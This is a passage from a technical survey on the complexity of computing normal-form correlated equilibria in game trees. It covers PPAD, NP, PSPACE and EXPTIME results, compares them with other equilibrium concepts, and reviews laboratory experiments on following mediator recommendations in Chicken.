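rounds, where *n* is now the number of end points in the learner's own decision tree and *c* is a positive constant. Unlimited computing power does not help, and the adversary can fix all the payoffs in advance. The result first appeared in a short preprint, *A Lower Bound on Swap Regret in Extensive-Form Games* (2024).

Dagan and colleagues had already proved a similar bound for tables, using an adversary that rewards one plan at a time and gives nothing to the rest. Payoffs in a tree cannot do this, because a plan that differs from the rewarded one at a single information set usually earns almost as much. Anagnostides and colleagues instead use an adversary that draws target plans at random from a tree with many two-way choices. A plan gains for each choice on which it agrees with the current target and loses for each on which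 it disagrees. Two random plans agree on about half the choices, so a plan that matches one target earns the full reward against it, but its gains and losses nearly cancel against the others. The tree can hold exponentially many such targets, and a learner cannot guess one before it appears.

This bound does not apply to an algorithm that can inspect the whole tree, and it does not directly cover players who learn by playing one another. Peng and Rubinstein prove a weaker result for the second case in *The complexity of approximate (coarse) correlated equilibrium for incomplete information games*. Unless every PPAD problem can be solved in only slightly more than polynomial time, players who use polynomial-time learning methods need more rounds than any fixed power of the logarithm of the number of information sets.

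### From an approximate Nash equilibrium to an exact NFCE

In November 2026, Cheval and colleagues proved that finding an exact NFCE is in PPAD for any tree with perfect recall and rational payoffs and chance probabilities. They derived the results with interactive help from OpenAI's model GPT Astra 6.2. The two-player case follows from older work, because every such tree has a Nash equilibrium with rational probabilities and finding one is in PPAD. With three or more players, some games, such as Nash's poker game, have only Nash equilibria with irrational probabilities. The proof therefore starts from an approximate Nash equilibrium and repairs it to get an exact NFCE.

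The starting point is Kousha Etessami's 2021 proof that finding behaviour strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating is in PPAD. This holds even when ε is so small that writing it takes polynomially many digits.

The next step turns each behaviour strategy into a mixture of a few plans. Let $d_i$ be the total over player *i*'s information sets, counting one less than the number of moves at each. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo's 1996 work implies that $d_i+1$ plans are enough. In the game with 20 signals, $d_i$ is 20, so the player needs at most 21 plans. To choose action A with probability $a_k$ after each signal *k*, the player draws one random number between 0 and 1 before play and chooses A after signal *k* if the number is below $a_k$. The 20 thresholds divide the range into at most 21 intervals, and each interval gives one plan. A separate draw for each signal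 would give every end point the same probability as the single draw does, but it could produce any of the 2<sup>20</sup> plans.

If the players draw from these small mixtures independently, the result is an approximate NFCE. In this two-player game, it gives positive probability to at most 21 × 21 = 441 joint plans, but with many players there can be too many to list. Suppose chance picks one of 30 players, who then chooses between two moves. The tree has 60 end points, but if all the players mix, over a billion joint plans have positive probability.

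Cheval and colleagues shorten the list without changing any player's gain from any deviation. They rewrite the gain as

$$R_i(s_i,s_i')=\sum_z\bigl[\chi_i(s_i',z)-\chi_i(s_i,z)\bigr]\,F_i(s_i,z).$$

The bracket compares which end points player *i*'s two plans permit and does not depend on the mediator. $F_i(s_i,z)$ is the product of the chance probability of *z*, player *i*'s payoff at *z*, and the probability that the mediator recommends $s_i$ to player *i* and gives the others plans that permit *z*. The mediator's distribution affects the gains only through the values of $F_i$.

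Only some of these numbers need to stay the same. In the game with 20 signals, the gain from an alternative plan is the sum of the gains from changing the move after each signal where the plans differ, so 20 numbers determine the gains from all 2<sup>20</sup> alternatives to a given recommendation. In general, $d_i$ numbers are enough for each recommendation to player *i*. Player *i* has at most $d_i+1$ recommendations, so $\sum_i d_i(d_i+1)$ numbers determine every gain in the game.

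Each joint plan contributes a list of these numbers, and the mediator's distribution averages the lists. By Carathéodory's theorem, any average of points in a space of *D* dimensions is also an average of at most *D* + 1 of them. Some distribution over at most

$$K=1+\sum_i d_i(d_i+1)$$

of the joint plans therefore gives every player exactly the same deviation gains. In the game with 20 signals, *K* is 1 + 2 × 20 × 21 = 841. The 441 joint plans are already fewer than that, so no shortening is necessary. In the game with 30 players, the list falls from over a billion joint plans to at most 61.

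The algorithm avoids writing out the long list by adding one player at a time. It keeps a short list of partial joint plans, extends each with every plan in the next player's mixture, and solves a linear program to shorten the list again. In the calculation, players who have not yet been added still draw their plans independently.

The distribution is still only approximate, so the algorithm keeps its list of joint plans and uses a linear program to find probabilities that minimize *t*, the largest gain from deviating. The program does not need a constraint for each of the exponentially many alternative plans, because it can find a player's best alternative by working backwards through that player's information sets. In the game with 20 signals, this means choosing the better move after each signal separately.

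It remains to show that the smallest possible *t* is exactly zero. A linear program reaches its minimum at a corner, where the unknowns solve a system of linear equations. The solution is a ratio of whole numbers, and the size of the game limits the denominator. For any list of at most *K* joint plans, the smallest *t* is therefore either zero or at least

$$\eta=\frac{1}{\bigl((K+1)B\bigr)^{K+1}},$$

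where *B* is the product of the denominators of all the chance probabilities and of the payoffs after rescaling them to lie between 0 and 1. The algorithm starts from an approximate Nash equilibrium with an error of η/2. Its list of joint plans then allows a *t* of at most η/2, which is below η, so the smallest *t* must be zero. The linear program therefore finds an exact NFCE.

In the game with 20 signals, the required precision η is about 10<sup>−879,000</sup> if chance deals both signals in one move with 400 outcomes and all payoffs are 0 or 1. Writing η takes about three million binary digits, but the number of digits still grows only polynomially with the size of the tree. An approximation scheme whose running time is exponential in 1/ε could never get this close. At this precision, the weak measure of error that checks one incentive constraint at a time is also good enough.

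Every step after computing the approximate Nash equilibrium takes polynomial time, so finding an NFCE is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium. The proof also shows that every such tree has an exact NFCE short enough to write down. Noah Stein's 2007 thesis had already implied that an NFCE with at most *K* joint plans exists, but not that finding one is in PPAD.

Equilibria of general payoff tables can need longer lists of joint plans. *Settling the Support Complexity of Correlated Equilibria* (Soleymani, Jaillet and colleagues, 2026) shows that in two-player games where each player has *N* plans, an ε-approximate correlated equilibrium needs about log² *N*/ε⁴ joint plans in the worst case. A player with *d* two-way choices has 2<sup>*d*</sup> plans, so log² *N* grows like *d*², as *K* does. But *K* joint plans are enough for an exact equilibrium of the tree, while the number for general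 tables increases as ε shrinks.

### Hardness when the list must be short

Membership in PPAD puts only an upper limit on the difficulty of finding an NFCE. The natural way to prove that NFCEs are as hard to find as Nash equilibria is to show how to extract a Nash equilibrium from any NFCE. But NFCEs form a convex set, and according to Anagnostides and colleagues, no known technique for proving PPAD-hardness works for problems with convex solution sets. Limiting the number of joint plans in the support removes this obstacle, because a mixture of two NFCEs that each meet the limit can exceed it.

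Cheval and colleagues prove that, for two-player trees with perfect recall, finding an NFCE whose support is limited to at most $(d_1+1)(d_2+1)$ joint plans is PPAD-complete. The same is true if the limit is the larger of that number and |*V*|²/36, rounded down, where |*V*| is the number of nodes in the tree. The second number alone can be too small to allow any equilibrium. For example, matching pennies, in which one player wants two coins to match and the other wants them to differ, has a tree with seven nodes, so the limit would be one joint plan, but no single joint plan is an equilibrium.

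The proof starts from a two-player game given as a payoff table, with *r* moves per player, for which finding an approximate Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard. It builds a game tree that begins with a public coin toss. After heads, the players play the table game. After tails, each player picks one of *m* labels, and player 1 wins if the labels match and player 2 wins if they differ.

In any NFCE of this tree, player 1's recommendation must leave all of player 2's labels equally likely, or player 1 could gain by guessing the most likely one. Likewise, player 2's recommendation must leave all of player 1's labels equally likely, or player 2 could gain by picking the least likely one. Producing this much uncertainty takes at least *m*² joint plans. The limit $(d_1+1)(d_2+1)$ equals (*m* + *r* − 1)² here, which is barely more than *m*² when *m* is at least 8*r*³. The mediator can then barely correlate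 the players' moves in the table game as well. Because those moves are nearly independent, they form an approximate Nash equilibrium of the table.

These particular trees are easy without the limit. An algorithm can find a correlated equilibrium of the *r*-by-*r* table by linear programming and draw the two labels uniformly and independently. This gives an exact NFCE with at most *m*²*r*² joint plans, which is still a polynomial number, so the difficulty comes from the limit. Even *K*, the bound in the membership proof, is too loose for the hardness argument to work, because it is about 2*m*² here.

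### Polytope games

Anagnostides and colleagues proved a broader hardness result in their October 2026 article on fixed sets. It covers polytope games, in which each player picks a point in a region with flat sides, and a player's payoff is linear in their own point when the others' points are fixed. Games on trees are a special case. Let *N* now be the length of the game's description. When the number of players is constant, finding an ε-approximate correlated equilibrium with at most *N<sup>C</sup>* joint choices in its support is PPAD-hard for every fixed *C* ≥ 1, provided that ε is exponentially small in a polynomial of *N*.

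The same is true for an error of *N*<sup>−*c*</sup>, for some constant *c* > 0 that depends on *C*, if the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture holds. The conjecture is that certain circuit problems stay PPAD-hard even when a small fraction of the gates may fail. OpenAI has announced a proof of it, but this part of the theorem is still conditional in the article.

A polynomial-time algorithm can only write out a list of polynomial length, and the theorem covers every polynomial limit. For polytope games at these precisions, it therefore rules out every polynomial-time algorithm that lists its joint choices, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time.

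Finding a Nash equilibrium is computationally equivalent to finding a fixed point, a point that a function *f* maps to itself. The article starts from a game in which player 1 wants to match player 2's point, and player 2 wants to match *f* of player 1's point. In a correlated equilibrium, each recommended point must be the average of what the player is trying to match, so every point recommended to player 1 is an average of values of *f* at points recommended to player 1. A finite set with this property is called a fixed set, and it need not contain a fixed point. For example, if *f* rotates a square by 90 degrees, the four corners form a fixed set, but the only fixed point is the centre.

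The proof obtains a fixed point by slowing the function down, so that a point *x* moves only a small fraction α of the way to *f*(*x*). A cycle of *k* points then fits within a distance of about *k*α, so all its points move in nearly the same way under *f*. These movements add up to zero around the cycle, so each must be small, and every point is nearly fixed. General fixed sets are harder to control, so the proof runs copies of *f* at several speeds at once and shows that at least one copy yields an approximate fixed point. GPT-6 Astra supplied this argument. The last step replaces the squared distances in the payoffs with extra linear constraints on the players' choices.

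### Trees without a limit

The hardness result for polytope games does not extend to game trees, because its proof uses regions that are not the kind trees produce. Anagnostides and colleagues still list the complexity of finding a correlated equilibrium in extensive-form games as open in the 17 November 2026 version of their article. Cheval and colleagues also leave open whether finding an NFCE without a support limit is PPAD-hard, and whether it is hard under looser limits than theirs.

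There is some evidence both for and against a fast algorithm for finding an NFCE. Anagnostides and colleagues report an efficient method for finite-horizon Markov games with a fixed number of players, so an exponential number of plans does not by itself make the problem hard. Weaker equilibrium concepts are also easier to compute. For example, Wan Huang and Bernhard von Stengel showed in 2008 how to find an EFCE in polynomial time. However, the lower bound on swap regret rules out the most familiar approach to a fast algorithm for NFCEs.

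The gap also extends to approximate equilibria. The learning methods run in polynomial time only when the error ε is fixed. Nobody has found an algorithm for trees that computes an ε-approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in both the size of the tree and 1/ε, or proved that this problem is PPAD-hard.

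## Finding the best equilibrium

The algorithm that shows finding an NFCE is in PPAD starts from an approximate Nash equilibrium and returns whatever NFCE it can build from it. A mediator who can choose the distribution would prefer a good equilibrium. In the entry game with *w* = 10, the players' expected payoffs total 28 in several equilibria but only about 24.6 in the worst. An economist who wants to know how much coordination could help also needs the best equilibrium, because a worse one would give an underestimate.

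Computer scientists study the search for the best equilibrium through a yes-or-no question called the threshold problem: given a game tree and a number λ, does some NFCE give the players a total expected payoff of at least λ? Computing the best total answers this question for every λ, so finding the best equilibrium is at least as hard as the threshold problem. For a game written as a table, one linear program solves the problem. For a tree, that program can be exponentially long, so the question is whether a more efficient method exists.

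### A formula turned into a game

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. Any choice that does so is a proof. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

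In 2008, von Stengel and Forges proved that the threshold problem for NFCEs is NP-hard even with two players and no chance moves. Their proof turns a formula into a game. The formula is a list of *m* clauses, all of which must hold, and each clause is a few literals (variables or negated variables), at least one of which must be true. A simple version of the game goes like this:

1. Each player names a clause without seeing the other's choice.
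2. Player 2 picks a literal from the clause that player 2 named.
3. Player 1 learns which variable is in that literal, but not the clause or whether the variable is negated, and calls the variable true or false.

Player 1 gets 1 if both players named the same clause, and player 2 gets 1 if they named different ones. Player 1 also gets 1 if the call makes player 2's literal true. The total payoff is therefore 2 if the literal is true and 1 if it isn't.

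The opening step generalises matching pennies and makes player 2 unpredictable, as the label game does in the PPAD-hardness proof. Player 1 can name a different clause and keep the same calls, which changes only the chance of a match. So whatever plan player 1 hears, player 2 must be equally likely to name each of the *m* clauses.

Player 1's plan assigns true or false to every variable. For a total of 2, player 2's literal must always be true under that assignment. Every clause can still come up, so every clause must contain a true literal, and the assignment satisfies the formula. Conversely, if a satisfying assignment exists, the mediator can recommend it to player 1, tell player 2 to pick true literals, and draw the two named clauses independently and uniformly. Neither player can then gain by disobeying. So an NFCE with a total of 2 exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

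If the formula is not satisfiable, each assignment fails at least one clause, and the total is at most 2 − 1/*m*. For example, the three clauses "*x*", "not *x* or *y*" and "not *x* or not *y*" cannot all be satisfied, because *x* must be true, and then the second clause requires *y* to be true while the third requires it to be false. The best NFCE makes both variables true, which satisfies two of the three clauses, for a total of 5/3.

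### Why the proof fails when advice comes later

An extensive-form correlated equilibrium (EFCE), in which players are told each recommended move only when they need it, reaches a total of 2 in the same game. The mediator draws the two named clauses independently and uniformly, as before, and tells player 2 to pick *x* from the first clause, *y* from the second and "not *y*" from the third. The call it recommends to player 1 now depends on player 2's clause. When the variable is *y*, the mediator recommends "true" if player 2 named the second clause and "false" if player 2 named the third.

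No single assignment satisfies the formula, but player 1 never hears a whole assignment. The calls are still secret when player 1 names a clause, so they cannot help player 1 guess what player 2 will name. A normal-form mediator using the same scheme would have to disclose the call for *y* at the start. If player 1 heard "*y* is false", player 1 could rule out the second clause and would then match player 2 more than a third of the time.

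Von Stengel and Forges show that in two-player games without chance moves, a polynomial number of linear constraints describes all the EFCEs. Linear programming can therefore find the best EFCE in polynomial time. Any other proof that the threshold problem for EFCEs is NP-hard in these games would also fail, unless P = NP.

Chance moves remove this advantage. Suppose chance, not the players, picks the clause. Player 2 sees the clause and picks a literal, player 1 sees the literal's variable and calls it true or false, and each player gets 1 if the call makes the literal true. The mediator draws the calls before chance moves, so they cannot depend on the clause. The total payoff is certain to be 2 only if the calls satisfy every clause at once, even if the mediator reveals them one at a time. The threshold problem is therefore NP-hard for EFCEs too. The players in this version have identical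 interests and would follow any sensible advice, so the only difficulty is finding good plans.

### Three gadgets

Cheval and colleagues found that early disclosure makes the threshold problem harder still when there are many players and chance moves. Their proof begins with the question of whether a formula is true under every assignment. The formula now consists of alternative terms, at least one of which must hold, and all the literals in that term must be true. Their example is

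$$(x_1\wedge x_2)\;\vee\;(\bar x_1\wedge\bar x_2\wedge x_3)\;\vee\;(\bar x_2\wedge\bar x_3),$$

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and a bar means "not".

In this game, an assignment player gives each variable a value, a formula player picks a term, and each variable has its own variable player. Chance picks one small subgame, called a gadget, uniformly at random from a list. In every gadget, the assignment player sets one variable, another player moves without seeing the value, and the game ends. The mediator aims for a total payoff of 1 at every end point the players reach.

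| Gadget | Who moves second | Total payoff of 1 if |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility, for each variable | The formula player picks a term | The term does not contain the opposite of the chosen value |
| Knowledge, for each variable player and each earlier variable | The variable player names the earlier variable's value | The named value is right |
| Doubt, for each variable | The variable player passes or bets on the variable's value | The variable player passes |

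Otherwise the total is 0. Each variable player receives 1 for a correct bet, −1 for a wrong one, and 0 in all other cases. A spectator with no moves receives whatever brings the total to 1 or 0.

In the compatibility gadgets, the formula player has only one information set, so it cannot tell which variable chance has picked. The recommended term must therefore agree with the values of all variables, so the assignment makes the formula true. To pass every knowledge gadget, the mediator must tell each variable player the correct values of all earlier variables. Play reaches only one gadget, but in an NFCE the players hear their advice for all of them at the start.

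This matters in the doubt gadgets. Variable player *i* already knows the values of $x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}$ from the rest of the plan. If that player thinks $x_i$ is true with probability *q*, betting on "true" gives 2*q* − 1 on average and betting on "false" gives 1 − 2*q*. The player is willing to pass only if neither is positive, so *q* must be exactly 1/2. Writing $\ell_i$ for the value of $x_i$, the probability of any complete assignment is then

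$$\Pr(\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(\ell_i\mid \ell_1,\dots,\ell_{i-1})=2^{-n}.$$

A mediator who achieves a total of 1 thus uses all 2<sup>*n*</sup> assignments equally often, and each must make the formula true. In the example, setting $x_1$ to false and $x_2$ to true makes all three terms false, so no NFCE has a total of 1.

An EFCE needs only two joint plans. The mediator tosses a coin to choose between making all three variables true, which satisfies the first term, and making them all false, which satisfies the last. In a doubt gadget, each variable player has heard only "pass", and the variable is equally likely to be true or false, so the player gains nothing by betting. If the mediator disclosed whole plans, variable player 2 would hear the value of $x_1$, infer that $x_2$ has the same value, and bet on it.

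### A tree of 2,040 end points and a billion joint plans

The same construction shows how long a description of the best equilibrium can be. With 30 variables and the formula "$x_1$ or not $x_1$", which is always true, the game has 30 compatibility gadgets, 435 knowledge gadgets and 30 doubt gadgets, and its tree has 2,040 end points. An NFCE with a total of 1 exists, but it must give positive probability to all 2<sup>30</sup> assignments, so its support contains more than a billion joint plans.

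Accepting a slightly lower payoff makes the list of joint plans much shorter. Suppose the mediator always tells everyone that all the variables are true, and tells the variable players to bet accordingly. They win every bet, so they obey. The total payoff is 1 in every gadget except the 30 doubt gadgets, so the average is 465/495 ≈ 0.94. This requires only one joint plan, while getting the remaining 6% requires a billion more.

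In July 2026, Cheval and colleagues asked whether this blow-up might also make it hard to find any NFCE at all. Their later PPAD proof partly resolves this concern. The NFCE it produces always has a short list of joint plans, so each player can hear only a few recommendations. By contrast, in the best NFCE of the 30-variable game, the last variable player alone can hear 2<sup>29</sup> different plans, and the incentive constraints must hold after each one.

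The threshold problem is hard because the formula must be checked against the assignments in the list. The list's length alone does not prove hardness, because a long list with a regular pattern can have a short description, such as "all assignments equally often".

### Alternating quantifiers

The class PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes NP, and most computer scientists think it is much larger. Its standard hard problem is to decide whether a formula with quantifiers, such as "for every *x* there is a *y* such that, for every *z*, …", is true. One can think of this as a contest in which one side chooses the "for every" variables, the other chooses the "there is" variables, and each choice can depend only on earlier ones.

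To represent such a formula, Cheval and colleagues keep the three gadgets but give a variable player and a doubt gadget only to the "for every" variables. Each variable player still has a knowledge gadget for every earlier variable of either kind. The mediator can now choose the values of the "there is" variables freely, as long as those values do not reveal the value of a later "for every" variable.

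For every *x*, there is a *y* that makes the formula "*x* and *y* have the same value" true. In the corresponding game, *x* comes before *y*, so the variable player for *x* hears nothing about *y*. The mediator tosses a coin to make both variables true or both false, and gets a total of 1. Reversing the quantifiers gives the false statement "there is a *y* that equals every *x*". The variable player for *x* now hears the value of *y* first. If *x* always equals *y*, that player also knows *x* and will bet. If *x* is equally likely to be true or false given *y*, it differs from *y* half the time.

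A total of 1 is possible exactly when the quantified formula is true, so the threshold problem is PSPACE-hard. The mediator's distribution must cover every choice of the "for every" variables and a successful reply to each. The problem remains hard even for a fixed threshold, but the number of players must be allowed to grow, because each "for every" variable needs its own player.

### Up to the cost of writing out the table

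Writing out the whole table and running the linear program takes exponential time, so the threshold problem is in EXPTIME. PSPACE lies inside EXPTIME, and nobody has proved that they differ, so the PSPACE result did not rule out a method that needs much less memory than the table.

Florian Horn, one of Cheval's co-authors, closed that gap in a 2026 preprint. Cheval and colleagues report that Horn strengthened the lower bound to EXPTIME-hardness, which matches the upper bound in the table. According to the preprint's title, the threshold problem for NFCEs in extensive-form games with chance is EXPTIME-complete.

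No polynomial-time algorithm can find the best NFCE in every tree with chance moves. This follows from EXPTIME-completeness, because EXPTIME-complete problems are proven to have no polynomial-time algorithm. NP-hardness alone would rule one out only if P ≠ NP, which is a conjecture. Finding an NFCE, not necessarily the best one, might still turn out to be easy.

Much less is known about trees without chance moves. In an earlier version of their article, Cheval and colleagues claimed that PSPACE-hardness holds for them too. Their argument replaced the chance move with a generalisation of the matching-pennies round from 2008, but they later found that this was not enough and withdrew the claim. In the July 2026 version, they list this case as open, along with games with a fixed number of players. For two players without chance moves, they give only NP-hardness as a lower bound. They suggest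 looking first for two-player trees without chance moves in which the best NFCE needs exponentially many joint plans.

### When the best Nash equilibrium is easier

In a game given as a table, the best correlated equilibrium is easy to find, but finding the best Nash equilibrium is hard. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that the threshold problem for Nash equilibrium is NP-complete with two players. With three or more players, it is complete for ∃ℝ (the existential theory of the reals), the class of problems that amount to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This class lies between NP and PSPACE.

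Cheval and colleagues show that the Nash problem remains in ∃ℝ when games are given as trees instead of tables. Behaviour strategies need only one unknown for each move at each information set. A player's expected payoff is a polynomial in these unknowns, and under perfect recall a modest number of inequalities expresses the player's best payoff from deviating. The problem can then be written as a polynomial-sized system which requires that the strategies are valid, that no player can gain by deviating, and that the total payoff is at least λ.

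So in trees the order of difficulty reverses, and the best NFCE appears harder to compute than the best Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium of a tree has a short description however large the table is, because the players randomise independently. The best NFCE can require a separate probability for each of exponentially many joint plans. The first version of the article, from July 2025, called the best correlated equilibria "provably harder" to compute than the best Nash equilibria. The revision adds the condition that ∃ℝ and PSPACE are different, which nobody has proved. With Horn's result, it is enough to assume that ∃ℝ and EXPTIME are different, which is a weaker condition.

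Every Nash equilibrium is an NFCE, so the best NFCE is at least as good for the mediator as the best Nash equilibrium. A mediator who cannot find the best NFCE can use the best equilibrium of a simpler kind instead.

### Concepts with shorter descriptions

For EFCEs and the coarse and agent-form concepts, the threshold problem is NP-complete in games with chance moves and any number of players. Earlier work had established most of the hardness results. Cheval and colleagues proved the matching upper bound by showing that the best equilibrium can always be described with a short list of joint plans, so every "yes" answer has a short proof.

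Two kinds of probability are enough to calculate players' payoffs and incentives in an EFCE. The first is the probability, for each end point, that the recommendations allow play to reach it, provided chance moves do too. The second is the probability, for each information set *h*, recommended move *a* and end point, that the player receives *a* at *h* and everyone else's plans permit that end point. Together, these determine what the player would gain by disobeying from then on. The number of such probabilities is at most the product of the numbers of players, information sets, end points and moves.

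By Carathéodory's theorem, which also shortened the list in the PPAD proof, some distribution gives exactly the same values while using at most one more joint plan than there are probabilities. The list of those plans is the short proof. A checker uses a linear program to test whether some choice of probabilities for these plans gives an equilibrium with a total of at least λ. For an NFCE, the same approach would need separate probabilities for every whole plan a player might hear, and there can be exponentially many such plans.

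The table shows how hard the threshold problem is for each concept.

| Concept | Two players, no chance moves | Any number of players, with chance moves |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | NP-complete | ∃ℝ-complete |
| NFCE | NP-hard | EXPTIME-complete |
| EFCE | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Extensive-form coarse | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Normal-form coarse | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
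| Agent-form | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Agent-form coarse | NP-complete | NP-complete |

The agent-form entries for two players settle a question that von Stengel and Forges left open. The proof uses a game built from a Boolean formula and played by a spoiler and an opponent. The spoiler can end play at once or pick a clause and then a literal from it. The opponent sees only the literal's variable and calls it true or false. If the spoiler ends play or the literal comes out true, the spoiler gets −1 and the opponent gets 2. If the literal comes out false, both get 0. When the formula is satisfiable, the mediator can tell the spoiler to end play, and also recommend a true literal in each clause in case the spoiler disobeys.

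In the agent-form version, a spoiler who picks a clause must still choose the recommended literal, because a separate agent makes that choice. The result is −1 again, so the spoiler may as well end play. If the formula is not satisfiable, some clause has a false recommended literal at least part of the time, and the spoiler gains by picking that clause. So a total of 1 is possible exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The proof does not carry over to EFCEs, where a disobedient spoiler could choose any literal in the clause, including a false one.

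According to Cheval and colleagues, Farina and Sandholm showed in 2020 that the best EFCE of a two-player game can still be computed in polynomial time even with chance moves, if both players see every one. When chance moves are private, even approximating the best total payoff can be hard. For normal-form coarse equilibria, it is NP-hard to get within some fixed percentage of it.

The best equilibrium can be much easier to compute when the mediator listens during play. For Zhang and Sandholm's communication and certification equilibria, polynomial-time algorithms find the best outcome in general trees, including those with chance moves. Because the mediator in these equilibria has a memory, its strategy can be described briefly, much like the behaviour strategy of a player with perfect recall. Choosing the best distribution for the normal-form mediator is the hardest problem in the table,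 although that mediator has the simplest job once the distribution is fixed.

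## Mediators in practice: laboratory tests and replacement by conversation

A mediator who has found a good equilibrium still needs the players to follow it. The definition guarantees only that each player does best by obeying if the others obey. To test whether people obey, experimenters have acted as the mediator, mostly in two-player games where each player chooses once between two moves, so a plan is just a move.

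### Three experiments with Chicken

The three experiments below all used versions of Chicken. The table gives a player's payoffs, with X as the aggressive move.

| Experiment | X against X | X against Y | Y against X | Y against Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cason and Sharma | 3 | 48 | 9 | 39 |
| Duffy and Feltovich | 0 | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| Bone and colleagues | 2 | 17 | 11 | 14 |

Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, privately recommended (X, Y) and (Y, X) with probability 0.375 each and (Y, Y) with probability 0.25. If both players obey, each has an expected payoff of 31.125, compared with 28.5 from a coin toss between the two pure Nash equilibria. According to Duffy and Feltovich, subjects followed roughly 80% of recommendations in the baseline treatment. They earned more than the mixed Nash equilibrium payoff but less than the correlated equilibrium payoff.

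This distribution is a demanding test because a subject who hears Y is indifferent between obeying and switching to X, even when she expects the other player to obey. She should think that the other player heard X with probability 0.6. Obeying then has an expected payoff of 9 × 0.6 + 39 × 0.4 = 21, and switching has an expected payoff of 3 × 0.6 + 48 × 0.4, which is also 21. If she expects the other player to follow each recommendation only 80% of the time, the probability of meeting X drops to 0.56, and she does better to disobey because X yields 22.8 and Y yields 22.2.

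Cason and Sharma also had subjects play against robots that always followed recommendations, and the subjects then played the correlated equilibrium. They still did so when other human subjects received the robots' earnings, even though subjects who cared about someone else's payoff had as much reason to disobey as before. Cason and Sharma concluded that people disobey because they are unsure what the other player will do, rather than because of social preferences.

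Duffy and Feltovich ran 16 sessions with 12 subjects each, 192 in all. Every subject played 20 rounds with recommendations and 20 without, against changing opponents. The instructions gave the distribution and pointed out that following the recommendations was optional. Each session used one of four distributions:

| Name | (X, X) | (X, Y) and (Y, X), each | (Y, Y) | Payoff if both obey | Followed, all rounds | Followed, last five rounds |
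|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 6.33 | 73% | 76% |
| Nash | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 6 | 67% | 70% |
| Bad | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 4.8 | 54% | 53% |
| Very good | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 6.8 | 60% | 51% |

The first three are correlated equilibria, but "Very good" is not, because a player who hears Y is almost sure to face an opponent playing Y and would rather choose X. Subjects who ignored the recommendations and played the mixed Nash equilibrium would still match between 48% and 58% of them, so the rates in the last two rows are little better than chance.

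Forges and Ray cite this experiment as showing that subjects follow about 75% of recommendations that come from an equilibrium and 53% of those that don't. But the 53% is for the "bad" distribution, which is also an equilibrium, though it has a lower payoff than the mixed Nash equilibrium (5.4). The results therefore suggest that people follow recommendations when these form an equilibrium and also give players more than they could get without them.

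Even the good recommendations barely raised payoffs. Subjects averaged 5.44 points a round with them and 5.39 without recommendations, and both members of a pair obeyed only 53% of the time. In the rounds without recommendations, the two players' choices were roughly independent. Duffy and Feltovich take this as a sign that correlated equilibrium may be hard to observe without an outside signal, even though Aumann's 1987 theorem does not require a mediator.

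Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues (2024), in *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices*, used the payoffs from the part of the entry game that follows In. Their 96 subjects played 20 rounds in groups of eight, with a new partner each round. Half the groups got recommendations from a public device, a coin toss between (X, Y) and (Y, X), so called because each player can infer the other's recommendation from their own. The other half got recommendations from a private device, which chose (X, Y), (Y, X) or (Y, Y) with equal probability. Both devices give 14 points on average if everyone obeys.

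Subjects followed 78% of the public device's recommendations and 72% of the private one's, a difference that was not statistically significant. The rates for X and Y differed more. The last column of the table uses the observed obedience rates instead of assuming that the other player always obeys.

| Device | Recommendation | Followed | Gain from obeying if the other always obeys | Gain at the observed rates |
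|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Y | 88% | 9 | 5.3 |
| Private | Y | 75% | 3 | 2.4 |
| Public | X | 69% | 3 | 1.5 |
| Private | X | 65% | 3 | 0.05 |

A subject who hears X from the private device knows that the other player heard Y. But the other player ignores that advice a quarter of the time, and at that rate X and Y pay almost the same. Obedience falls from row to row along with the gain from obeying, calculated at the observed obedience rates. This fits the idea that subjects doubted each other but doesn't prove it, because the obedience rates themselves determine those gains. Bone and colleagues suggest instead that Y looks safer and that some subjects were trying to reach the cooperative outcome (Y, Y).

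### Reasons for obeying and disobeying

Subjects might obey out of habit or to please the experimenter. The "very good" distribution checked for this, since such subjects would have followed its recommendations too. In both the "bad" and "very good" treatments, subjects began by following about 75% of the recommendations to play Y and ended by following just over half. A high rate in early rounds is therefore weak evidence that people understand the incentive constraints. Duffy and Feltovich also concede that the word "recommendation" may have led some subjects to obey.

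Misjudged probabilities are harder to rule out. A referee pointed out to Duffy and Feltovich that the conditional probabilities are 0, 1/2 or 1 in the two treatments where obedience was high, but involve thirds in the "bad" treatment and ninths in the "very good" one. Their experiment can't separate the effect of harder arithmetic from that of lower payoffs. Bone and colleagues removed most of the arithmetic by explaining the conditional probabilities in the instructions and telling subjects that obeying pays more on average if the other player obeys. Subjects still followed only 72% of the private recommendations, about the same as in Duffy and Feltovich's "good" treatment. The payoffs differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that arithmetic was not the main obstacle.

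Doubt about the other player can also be self-fulfilling. In the "bad" treatment, when a subject was told to play X, an opponent who obeyed at average rates would have played X about 40% of the time. At that rate, X and Y have the same expected payoff in this game, so the subject had no reason to obey. Duffy and Feltovich found no significant link between following these recommendations and earning more.

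Fairness also seems to matter, despite what Cason and Sharma concluded from their tests with robots. In *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated-equilibrium recommendations*, Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal tested six versions of Battle of the Sexes, the kind of game that follows entry in Myerson's example. Subjects were less likely to obey when the recommended outcome was more unequal or when disobeying cost less. Duffy and Feltovich read Cason and Sharma's results as showing that social preferences, doubt and error each had some effect.

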